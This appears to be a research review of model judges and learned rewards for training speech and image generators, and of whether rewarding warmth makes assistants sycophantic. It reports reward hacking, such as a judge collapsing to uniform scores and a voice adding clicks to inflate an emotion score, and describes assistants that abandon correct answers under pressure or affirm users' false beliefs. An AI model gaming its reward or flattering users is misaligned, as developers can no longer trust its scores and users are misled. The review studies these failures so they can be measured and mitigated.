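A developer could spot the problem at once if a judge's explanation included a phrase such as "this clip is louder". The audit searched the explanations for words that named each change. In the loudness test, UniSRM's explanations never contained words such as "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1% mentioned level, amplitude or decibels. All of them contained general terms such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality". The explanations rarely named the emotion either. Repetition was a partial exception, with four judges' explanations mentioning it in 5.7% to 27.9% of cases.

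In one example, SpeechJudge compared a neutral and a sad reading of the same sentence by the same person. It scored the neutral reading 9 and the sad one 2, and its explanation described the sad one as slow, flat and robotic. The sad reading was slow, but the explanation treated this as a fault of synthesis and did not mention that the speaker might sound sad.

A word search can't show what information led to a verdict, and the word "prosody" may sometimes refer to a relevant change. But a developer who checks such explanations for signs of bias will usually find none.

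### Swapping the order

A judge model's consistency is easy to test by running each pair twice, with the clips in opposite orders. *M5-TTS* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with VoiceJudge, an in-house model trained on about 100,000 human-labelled pairs, to compare a new TTS system with a rival on 311 pairs. The new system won 84.9% in one order and 86.5% in the other, but the winner changed in 23 pairs (7.4%).

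If one clip in each of those 23 pairs is really better, one of the judge's two verdicts on each pair must be wrong, so its error rate is at least 3.7%. The rate could be much higher, because consistent verdicts can also be wrong. A judge that always chose the louder clip, for example, would never contradict itself. Li and colleagues didn't collect human ratings to check the verdicts against. One system was also far ahead, so there were probably few close pairs in which the order of the clips could change the verdict.

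The order of the clips mattered much more in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*. When SpeechJudge's reasoning version compared wordings and didn't declare a tie, it chose the second clip 91.6% of the time. In the emotion test, the average gap between the two orders was 0.10 for SQ-LLM and 0.80 for UniSRM, where 1 would mean the order decided every verdict.

Averaging the two orders removes this bias from the totals but hides it. A pair whose winner changes with the order counts as half a win for each clip, so a judge that chooses mostly by order will appear nearly neutral between the clips. This may partly explain why the judges' preference against sad speech looked weaker than the listeners'.

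Judges can avoid order effects by scoring one clip at a time, but comparing clips directly makes them more sensitive to small differences in quality. It also makes them more sensitive to differences that shouldn't count, such as loudness. SQ-LLM gave the louder clips the same scores as the originals, yet favoured the louder ones at a rate of .591 when it compared them directly.

### Judging meaning and judging sound

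When a voice assistant writes its own reply, a judge has to assess both the words and the delivery. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested these separately. Two spoken-dialogue models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, each answered 40 prompts about eight times. People scored the meaning of each answer from its transcript and the sound from its audio, both from 1 to 5. Four Gemini models and GPT-4o Audio then scored the same answers.

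The table shows the range of the five judges' correlations with human scores. The last two rows use rank correlations among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Comparison | Meaning | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| All VITA-Audio answers | .58 to .76 | .22 to .43 |
| All Kimi-Audio answers | .61 to .76 | .48 to .76 |
| VITA-Audio answers to the same prompt | .38 to .70 | .09 to .29 |
| Kimi-Audio answers to the same prompt | .46 to .70 | .20 to .51 |

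Across all of Kimi-Audio's answers, the best judge was as good on sound as on meaning. But every judge was worse on sound when it had to rank answers to the same prompt. Preference training depends on that kind of ranking, since both outputs in a preference pair answer the same prompt.

Some of the weakness may come from the answers being ranked. Eight answers to one prompt can differ widely in meaning, but the same model delivers them all in much the same voice. In the human scores for VITA-Audio, the variance within a prompt was 1.07 for meaning and 0.39 for sound. Small differences are harder to rank, and errors in the human scores affect the ranking more. Chen and colleagues don't report how well people agreed with each other on these rankings, so it isn't clear how far the judges fell short of what was possible.

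### When people still have to listen

A judge's individual mistakes matter less when a developer averages many verdicts. Song and colleagues used REAL to estimate how often each of the four strong TTS systems won its comparisons. The estimates gave the same ranking as the human win rates and correlated with them at .96, although four systems are very few for a correlation. But REAL underestimated one system's win rate by 14.6 points and overestimated another's by 13.4.

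Errors of this kind are what one would expect from an inaccurate judge. Suppose people prefer a new voice to an old one 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with them on 65% of pairs. If its mistakes are equally common in both directions, the new voice will win

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53

or 53% of the judge's comparisons. Even with 1,000 pairs, the developer could barely tell this from a tie. Running more pairs would solve that problem, but not a systematic bias. If the new voice is merely louder, more pairs will only make the judge's mistaken preference look more certain.

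Model judges are better suited to screening, where a developer wants to discard bad outputs and can tolerate some errors. Zhang and colleagues had a speech model read each difficult sentence 100 times and used SpeechJudge to pick the best take. Listeners preferred that take to a random one more often than the reverse. A judge can also compare dozens of early versions of a voice so that people need to hear only the best few.

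To decide which pairs of clips need human raters, a developer can equalise loudness, trim silence and have the model judge each pair in both orders, then send people the pairs where the verdict changes or the scores are close. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly also recommend adding human raters where the AI's scores are close. People should also hear a random sample of the pairs with confident verdicts, because a biased model can give confident verdicts that are wrong.

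People still need to make the final comparison between two strong voices, where the best model judges in REAL's test were right only about two thirds of the time. People also need to rate emotional delivery, and to do the rating for any language or group of listeners the model hasn't been tested on. Checking a model judge against 200 human-labelled pairs measures its accuracy to within about seven points, which is enough to tell a judge that is right 83% of the time from one that is right 58% of the time, but not to choose between two with similar accuracy.

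## What happens when a generator is trained to win these comparisons?

A model that scores finished clips can also supply the reward for training a generator. Shen and colleagues used their speech reward model, GSRM, to train a Meta assistant that can listen and speak at the same time. Voice actors recorded 9,200 requests. The assistant produced four spoken replies to each, GSRM scored them, and training made the above-average replies more likely, with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Researchers call this algorithm group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

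Five people then compared replies from the trained and original assistants. The trained assistant won on naturalness for 82% of requests, lost on 12% and tied on 6%. It also won most comparisons of tone (74%), intonation (66%) and pacing (60%).

The test used only 50 requests, so the true rate behind the 82% result could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%, but even 69% would be a large gain. Training with GSRM's scores could produce such a gain even though they had a correlation of only 0.465 with human ratings on an unfamiliar system, because random errors, unlike a consistent bias, largely cancel out over thousands of replies.

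The raters heard one reply to each request and judged only how it sounded, not whether it was accurate. The reward didn't measure accuracy either, since it averaged GSRM's scores for naturalness and for plain, conversational wording. The team had also trained GSRM to score whether a reply suits its context, but left that score out of the reward. A chuckle that sounds charming once may be tiresome by the tenth reply, and a test of single replies can't detect this. The raters also didn't say whether they trusted the new voice more.

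### How the score and the quality come apart

Suppose a developer trains an image generator on the prompt "a plain, tired baker holding three loaves". The reward model gives 2 points for the right number of loaves and 1 point for each step of richer colour. The generator draws eight images per update. Their colour varies a little, but only one image in fifty has exactly three loaves, so the chance that none of the eight has three loaves is 0.98⁸, or 85%. In those updates, the rewards differ only because the colour varies, so training can improve only the colour.

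Viewers like a little more colour but not a lot. With made-up numbers, the results might be:

| Steps of added colour | Reward | Change in viewers' liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 |

The reward model learned from images with between zero and one step of added colour, a range in which more colour was better. Training then pushes the generator beyond that range, where the reward keeps rising but viewers like the images less.

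Reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards without doing what the developer wanted, can happen to judges as well as generators. Shen and colleagues trained the judge GSRM by reinforcement learning, with a penalty equal to the distance between its score and the human rating. GSRM began giving nearly every clip the same score, since a middling score is rarely far from the human rating. Its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.249 to 0.012.

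### Voices that turn flat or start to click

Shin and colleagues trained a Korean call-centre voice to produce speech that a recogniser could transcribe accurately. Its intonation became flat during training on 1.6 million sentences. The reward didn't measure intonation, and flat speech is probably easier for a speech recogniser to transcribe.

The team then added speaker similarity to the reward. The error rate jumped to 42.63%, partly because the voice often failed to stop after reading the sentence. Listeners still rated this version above the flat one (Elo 879 against 754), which suggests how much they disliked the monotone.

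A flat voice can have causes other than a bad reward. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, attribute flat delivery in ordinary speech models to a design that generates sound from internal states trained mainly to predict text.

Rewards for emotion can cause different faults. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a Mandarin voice using the output of an emotion-recognition model as the reward. Their starting method, DiffRO, directly calculates which changes to the speech would raise the reward fastest, so it also quickly exploits the reward model's mistakes. The voice learned to add mouth clicks and harsh "p" and "t" sounds, which the reward model scored as strong emotion.

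To make the reward model harder to fool, the team softened the emotion labels so that its predictions would be less confident, blended pieces of clips with different emotions, and trained the model on small distortions chosen to mislead it. Twenty listeners then rated 50 sentences from each version of the voice on a five-point scale.

| Version | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
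| Trained to imitate emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| Trained with the hardened reward model | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

The ordinary reward model made the voice more emotional but no more natural. The voice scored slightly lower on naturalness than the original, but the difference is well within the margin of error, so the ratings don't confirm that the clicks made it worse overall. The hardened reward model improved the scores for both emotion and naturalness.

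According to *HPRO* (2026), pursuing higher emotion scores in other systems can make speech very hard to understand. In those systems, the same units of sound carry both the words and the feeling, so exaggerating one can damage the other. HPRO uses separate units for content and style, and trains the content units on transcription and the style units on emotion.

### Images that share a look

Image generators trained on preference rewards often drift toward a recognisable style. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, a reward model built from the HPDv2 dataset, and its images became oversaturated. Training it on a different reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark, so the style depends on the reward model.

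The table shows how HPSv2 training changed other automatic scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether images followed their prompts.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward score | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Prompt requirements met | 61.3% | 58.8% |
| Requested style shown | 83.9% | 75.2% |

The three quality scores rose even though they weren't part of the reward, while the images followed their prompts less well. A developer therefore can't rule out over-optimisation by checking the images with a second preference model, because that model may share the first one's biases.

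*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on two sizes of the generator Janus-Pro. Training on HPSv2 made colours vivid but images less faithful to the prompt. Rewarding faithfulness to the prompt produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Every reward left structural defects, such as duplicated limbs and, in one image, a human body with a bear's head.

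The reward models often couldn't detect these defects. The team made 202 pairs in which one image had a defect and the other didn't. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, and a common aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. An object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, since it can still identify a chair when one leg is twisted.

HPSv2 training improved the smaller Janus-Pro on all three of GPT-4o's scores, which were for prompt match, realism and beauty. For the larger Janus-Pro, beauty rose from 0.55 to 0.65 but realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47. This may be because a weaker generator has more faults that the reward model can detect and training can fix. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge of realism, though, and in an earlier test it did no better than chance at spotting impossible human poses.

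Preference training can also reduce variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that FLUX.1-dev produced nearly identical faces for prompts that call for different people after it was trained with two standard methods, using a later version of HPSv2 as the reward model. Mannering and colleagues note that the raters behind that reward model were instructed to consider "personal aesthetic appeal". The model may therefore have learned to score certain faces higher.

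The strength of the drift penalty, β, helps explain how a mild preference can become a uniform look. In the derivation of DPO, fully optimised training multiplies an output's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose a generator draws two kinds of face equally often, and one has a reward 0.5 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 62% of viewers prefer that face. If β is 0.1, training makes it exp(5), or about 148, times as common as the other, so it appears in more than 99% of images. If β is 1, it appears in 62%.

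### Limiting the drift

The penalty also limits how far a single quality can move. In the colour example, suppose the colour of the generator's images follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one step, and training shifts the average by s steps. The reward rises by s and the average penalty is βs²/2, so training settles where

s − βs²/2

is highest, at s = 1/β. With β at 1, the images gain one step of colour, which viewers like best. With β at 0.5, they gain two steps and viewers are no happier than at the start. The reward alone can't show a developer which setting is right, because it is always higher with a weaker penalty.

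A penalty on drift can also help training improve the qualities it rewards. *GROW* (2026) describes tests on a text-to-speech model rewarded for intelligibility and speaker similarity. Without the penalty, word error rate improved only modestly, and speaker similarity didn't improve. Fish Audio dropped this kind of penalty but limited drift in other ways, so its success doesn't show that generators can safely drift without limit.

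Chen and colleagues also found that, in assistants that write and speak their own replies, preference training often improved the words but made the voice worse. Training applies a single score for the whole reply to a long sequence of sound units, most of which have little to do with why the reply won.

To address this, they used preferences only to improve the words and kept the voice stable with ordinary training on good examples. Those examples get at least 20% of the weight in every update. Their share rises when all the sampled replies are poor or score about the same, because ranking them then provides little reliable information. The resulting models improved in both meaning and expressiveness on benchmarks.

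### Adding more rewards

If a reward leaves out something important, developers can add it. Hong and colleagues built a reward for images without visible defects. They used about 200 examples to refine a question about defects for a vision-language model, and the reward is the probability that the model answers "no". The reward was higher for the clean image in 80% of the test pairs. The table shows GPT-4o's scores for the larger Janus-Pro.

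| Reward | Prompt match | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 + object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2 + defect reward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Adding the object detector improved all three scores, but the images still looked saturated and had structural defects. Adding the defect reward raised realism much more than the detector did but reduced beauty somewhat, perhaps because the colours became less vivid. Adding a reward helps most when it detects a fault that the others miss.

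*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses an adversarial reward, in which the reward model keeps learning to tell generated images from reference images as the generator changes. Its sample images show less reward hacking than those from a standard method, but selected samples are weaker evidence than a blind comparison.

In speech, combining rewards has had mixed results. Adding speaker similarity made Shin and colleagues' training unstable, but in *GROW*, combining the rewards kept nearly all the gains that each produced alone. The two studies used different models and training methods, so similarity isn't necessarily a bad reward. Neither reward measures prosody.

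Newer systems add rewards for delivery. *EmphTTS* (2026) rewards emphasis to preserve variation in the voice. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) combines a drift penalty with rewards for correct content, normal duration, variety, and natural timing and pauses. It leaves dialects and detailed style instructions out of the first phase of training because those rewards don't measure whether the voice gets them right.

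Accuracy can also be a limit instead of a reward. In the system by Wang, Wei and colleagues, a model scores several spoken versions of a reply for emotion, prosody and naturalness, and each version must keep its word error rate within a fixed limit. Once a version meets that limit, making it flatter and slightly clearer does not raise its score.

### Rewarding wins instead of scores

Wang, Li and colleagues trace much of the trouble to how GRPO scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

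A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Four images with rewards of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304 therefore get the same values of A as images with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, namely about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training then gives a trivial difference in reward as much weight as a large one.

Pref-GRPO has a judge model compare every pair of images in a group and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. FLUX.1-dev trained this way met 69.5% of prompt requirements, compared with 63.6% for the best version trained on scores and 61.3% before training. The images also kept their original look.

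Win rates still have the scaling problem. If the judge consistently ranks four nearly identical images, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the formula again gives about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. But win rates do limit the influence of an extreme score. In a group of eight, an image that scores far higher than the rest can get a value of about 2.6, while the top image in a consistent ranking gets only 1.5.

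Pref-GRPO also used a different judge, a model that reasons about each pair, while the versions trained on scores used simpler reward models. The better results are encouraging, but some of the gain may come from the better judge. Pairwise rewards also inherit the judge's biases, so a judge that always prefers the louder clip would still reward loudness.

### Rewards that code can check

Some requirements don't need a learned judge. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* trains generators on prompts such as "three red circles to the left of two blue squares". A program finds the coloured shapes in the pixels, counts them and measures their positions, so richer colour or a glossier finish doesn't raise the score. If the circles are only part of the required distance to the left, the image gets partial credit. A penalty stops the generator from gaining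 reward by meeting only one easy requirement.

After training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium met every requirement on 28.3% of the test prompts, up from 2.8%. GPT-Image-2, a much stronger generator, did so on 86.9% without this training. The gains in counting and positioning carried over to ordinary prompts, so training with circles could plausibly improve images of the baker's loaves.

But no such program can check whether the baker looks tired. Word error rate is the nearest equivalent to these programs in speech, and the call-centre voice shows what can happen when a developer rewards only what is easy to check. The visual rewards worked better when combined with others, and adding them to existing rewards, including PickScore, improved both benchmark results and human preference.

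### Fresh human comparisons

As a generator changes, its outputs become less like the ones people originally judged. Shin and colleagues dealt with this by collecting 200 new human preference pairs from the current voice before each round of DPO. Separate blind comparisons gave these results:

| Version | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Trained for transcription accuracy | 2.20% | 754 |
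| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

All three DPO versions were rated at least 300 points higher than the flat voice. DPO started from the original voice, which hadn't gone flat, so the experiment shows that a few hundred human preference pairs can train a voice without flattening it. Shin and colleagues describe this as restoring prosody, but the experiment didn't test whether the pairs can repair a voice that is already flat.

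The second round's small lead over the original may be chance, but the drop in the third round is larger and harder to attribute to chance. Shin and colleagues suggest that the clips in each pair had become so similar that the choices carried less information.

Accumulated drift is another possible cause. Each round of DPO limited the change from the previous version, but nothing directly limited the total change from the starting model. Hu and colleagues avoid this in their image training by keeping each new version close to both the previous version and the starting model.

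The error rate kept improving in the third round while listeners' ratings fell, so a developer who watched only the error rate would have chosen a worse voice. Developers need human comparisons to decide when to stop training as well as to supply the training pairs.

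## Can rewarding a warm voice make an assistant flatter its user?

Training changed how the generators in the last section sounded or drew. For an assistant that composes its own replies, training can also change what it says. Rewarding the assistant for a warm voice that people like could teach it sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter its user against the evidence.

An assistant can adapt its manner to its user, including its tone, sympathy and politeness. It can also adapt its claims about what is true or wise. Researchers make much the same distinction in other terms. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, call the two sides demeanor and stance, while Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, call them affective and epistemic alignment. Some remarks involve both, such as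 "What a clever plan," which is friendly but also makes a claim about the plan.

### How one label can reward both

Suppose a caller says in tears that the airline has cancelled her flight, and adds that at least it has to pay her compensation. A storm caused the cancellation, and under the rules that apply to her she gets a refund but no compensation. The assistant could give any of four replies:

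| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Warm voice | "I'm so sorry. Yes, they'll have to pay you." | "I'm so sorry. They don't owe compensation for a storm, but you can get your fare back." |
| Neutral voice | "Yes, the airline has to pay compensation." | "No, the airline owes a refund but no compensation." |

Raters compare the warm false reply with the neutral true one. With made-up numbers, warmth is worth 1 point to every rater, and truth is worth 2 points to raters who know the rule. The others can't tell which claim is true, so truth earns nothing from them. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the warm false reply wins 27% of the time with raters who know the rule and 73% of the time with the rest. If 30% know the rule, its overall win rate is

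0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.59

The false reply wins even though every rater who can recognise the truth values it twice as much as warmth. A reward model trained on these labels would score the false reply about 0.37 points higher than the neutral true reply. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, fully optimised training would then multiply the false reply's odds against the true one by about 42.

This outcome is avoidable. Under the same assumptions, raters choose the true reply 61% of the time when both replies are warm. As with the images of the baker, a reward model can learn how much warmth and truth each affect raters' choices if the two vary separately. The risk is greatest when the warm replies in the data are also more often false, or when few raters know the answer.

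The effect also depends on which part of the assistant the reward trains. If a separate language model writes the script and a text-to-speech system only reads it aloud, rewarding the text-to-speech system for warmth can't change the script's claims. In a speech-to-speech model, the same reward could change both the words and the voice.

### Do audio models give in to the user?

*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SYAUDIO, the first benchmark for sycophancy in audio language models. Its 4,319 multiple-choice questions include questions about recordings of speech, music and everyday sounds, as well as spoken maths problems and moral scenarios. In most tests, a model answers, the user questions the answer without offering new evidence, and the model answers again.

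The benchmark has two scores. The misleading susceptibility score is the share of initially right answers that the model changes under pressure. The correction receptiveness score is the share of initially wrong answers that the model replaces with the right one. Both are necessary because a model that never changed an answer would score zero on each, which is the best possible result for susceptibility but the worst for receptiveness.

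The table averages the published results over the four sets of questions. The second and third columns also average over all five models, and the last two show the models that abandoned right answers most and least often overall.

| Pressure from the user | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Abandoned by Qwen2-Audio | Abandoned by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses mild doubt | 13% | 15% | 41% | 4% |
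| Says the answer has a problem | 14% | 16% | 40% | 5% |
| Rejects the answer outright | 17% | 18% | 41% | 10% |
| Asks "Are you sure?" | 15% | 18% | 34% | 9% |
| Suggests another answer | 21% | 13% | 56% | 6% |
| Builds another answer into the request | 39% | 46% | 59% | 24% |

In the last row, the user asks about the recording as if another answer were already a fact, rather than arguing with an answer. This had the strongest effect whether the user was right or wrong, and the models often followed the user in both cases. When the user supplied a particular wrong answer, more than 60% of the changed answers matched it in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and question set for which the team reports this figure. Random choice among the three remaining options would give 33%.

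Speech made the problem worse. On the maths and moral questions, three families of models abandoned 14% of right answers when both the question and the user's pressure were in text, 18% or 19% when one of them was spoken, and 42% when both were. The models also corrected fewer wrong answers when everything was spoken (23%) than when everything was in text (31%), so they hadn't simply become more open to feedback. Yao and colleagues suggest that models may retain a spoken question less reliably. If so, some of the changed answers may reflect confusion rather than deference, because the score counts any change, whatever the reason.

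The user's speaking rate had only a weak effect. The team generated the user's speech at half, normal and 1.5 times normal speed. With slower speech, models tended to abandon slightly fewer right answers and accept more corrections, but there were many exceptions. Background noise from a café or a forest had no consistent effect.

SYAUDIO tests whether models agree with what a user says about a recording or a spoken problem. It doesn't test whether they use a flattering tone, and the team didn't train any of them to sound warmer before scoring them. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may resist pressure better.

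The user's tone can also affect a model's behaviour, even when the words stay the same. *RoleBreak* (2026) generated the same user utterances in neutral, happy, angry and sad voices for long role-playing conversations. The spoken model's safety score varied by 4.5 points, but its score for emotion in its own voice varied by only 0.5, so a developer who listened only for changes in the model's tone would have missed most of the effect.

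### Do people like a flattering voice assistant?

Preference training can reinforce flattery only if raters favour it. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 616 people, about 450 of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. Another model then labelled a transcript sycophantic if GPT-4o reinforced the user's opinion without really challenging it. People in the sycophantic conversations reported more positive feelings and felt that the assistant agreed with them more.

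The researchers observed this sycophancy but didn't assign it, so it may not have caused the good feelings. For example, a user with mild opinions may both enjoy the conversation more and give the assistant less to challenge. Only about one conversation in eleven wasn't sycophantic, so the comparison group was small. The judging model read transcripts, so the result concerns GPT-4o's words rather than its tone of voice.

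*Designed to Please*, an undergraduate thesis (Feuer, 2026), reports an experiment that assigned 202 people a voice agent to plan a trip with. The agent had a male or female voice and was either more or less sycophantic. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how warm or competent people found the agent or how much they trusted it. But people placed more emotional trust in an agent of their own gender.

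If half of the participants got each version, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Planning a trip also gives people little reason to seek approval. The result is evidence against a large effect in short, practical conversations, but people might respond differently to flattery when discussing a quarrel or a personal failure.

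### Training text models to be warmer

The best-known evidence that a change of manner can alter a model's claims comes from a study of text, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, telling it to preserve each reply's meaning and factual accuracy. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

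The study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports that the warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a user who asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model said he had died in Berlin, but the warm one invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and said declassified documents supported the idea.

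The averages over all models and tasks are more modest than the headline range:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A plain question | 7.4 |
| A question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A question and a false belief | 11 |
| A question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were shorter than the originals', but this explained little of the difference in errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

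Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data may be more to blame than the warmth for the drop in accuracy. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. On average, accuracy on common misconceptions fell by 7 points with the original replies and 6 with the warm ones. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by 7 points with both, and on medical knowledge by 5.

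The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of larger models, and of their five models, only the smallest lost much general knowledge after warmth training. Heavy retraining may therefore damage small models regardless of tone, while warmth could still be the main cause of errors in larger ones.

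Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments supports the case against uniform warmth. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. With warm replies throughout, factual accuracy hardly changed, but the three models' scores on an honesty test, which checks whether they contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. A second version used a firm tone to resist sycophancy and a warm one for emotional support. One model's honesty score then rose by 20 points, and the others fell by 8 and 6. The test has only 125 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but all three models scored lower with uniform warmth than with a tone matched to the task.

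All of these models learned by imitating examples. Shi and colleagues also made one preliminary attempt at reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined. Critics of warmth would predict this outcome, although it comes from a single training run on one text model.

### Do raters reward agreement itself?

Raters could also teach sycophancy without caring about warmth. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared the advice of 11 language models with that of people. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were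 in the wrong, but the models took their side 51% of the time.

The Decoder, a technology news site, described an example in which someone asked about hanging their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

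Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Depending on the experiment, people who got sycophantic replies felt 25% to 62% more in the right than those who got critical ones, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, which raises the question of whether users could become emotionally dependent on it.

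One experiment varied the style of replies separately from their claims. Participants read replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on their view of the conflict or on quality ratings. People were rewarding the approval itself, at least in writing. A developer who collects overall ratings can therefore train a model to side with its users even if its tone stays neutral.

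In an experiment by Sun and Wang, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or stayed balanced, and either complimented them or didn't. Adopting the user's opinion increased trust when the chatbot gave no compliments, but reduced it when the chatbot did. People seem to have found the combination insincere. If raters react the same way, preference training might remove the obvious compliments and leave the agreement, which is harder to notice.

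Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show that a developer who follows users' ratings could end up with a less accurate assistant. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how often it was right when a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. It was right 81.9% of the time with instructions to be objective, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% with instructions to be strongly sycophantic. About 400 people then each used one of the versions to discuss policy or improve an email, and they rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was also instructed to stay respectful.

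The sycophantic versions weren't rated significantly higher than the ordinary model, but that model already agreed with users a good deal. A developer relying on ratings like these would have no reason to make it more independent.

### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to have trained an assistant on human preferences about vocal warmth and then measured the accuracy of its replies. The closest studies reward speech models for empathy. *EchoChat* (2026) uses a reward model that scores each spoken reply from 0 to 5 for empathetic content and 0 or 1 for whether the voice fits the user's emotional state. Neither score measures whether the reply is true. Yang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make replies suit the user's tone, with a reward model that learned from an automatic judge.

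Rewarding a warm voice may therefore increase sycophancy, but the evidence is indirect. The effect could be weaker than in text, because a voice can sound kind without any change to the words. It could also be stronger, since the models in SYAUDIO gave in much more often when the whole exchange was spoken.

### Can developers reward warmth separately?

A cold assistant may fail someone who is upset, so defenders of warmth can reasonably argue that developers should keep it and fix the reward. Several results suggest that how warm a model sounds and what it claims can change independently. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports training that made text models both warmer and safer. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models a description of the user's personality and background, which generally made them more emotionally supportive. The models also became more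 willing to challenge the user's assumptions when giving personal advice, but less independent in debates.

Developers can also train a model to keep correct answers under pressure. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on 5,000 examples of when to keep an answer and when to correct it. After training, the model abandoned fewer correct answers under every type of pressure and accepted more valid corrections. Two other audio models also became harder to mislead.

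The simplest safeguard for a voice assistant is to check that a reply is true, then have listeners compare two spoken versions of it. Both versions make the same claims, so listeners can't favour a false claim by choosing the voice they prefer. Other raters can judge the claims from transcripts, where a pleasant voice can't influence them.

The developer still has to combine the two judgments. Suppose a reply gets 1 point for being warm and c points for being true. A neutral true reply then scores higher than a warm false one only if c is more than 1. If an automatic checker labels replies as true or false and is right 80% of the time, a true reply gets an average of 0.8c points for accuracy and a false one gets 0.2c, so c has to be more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Rewarding warmth only in replies that pass the accuracy check would keep warmth from making up for inaccuracy, but the checker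 would still pass some false replies by mistake.

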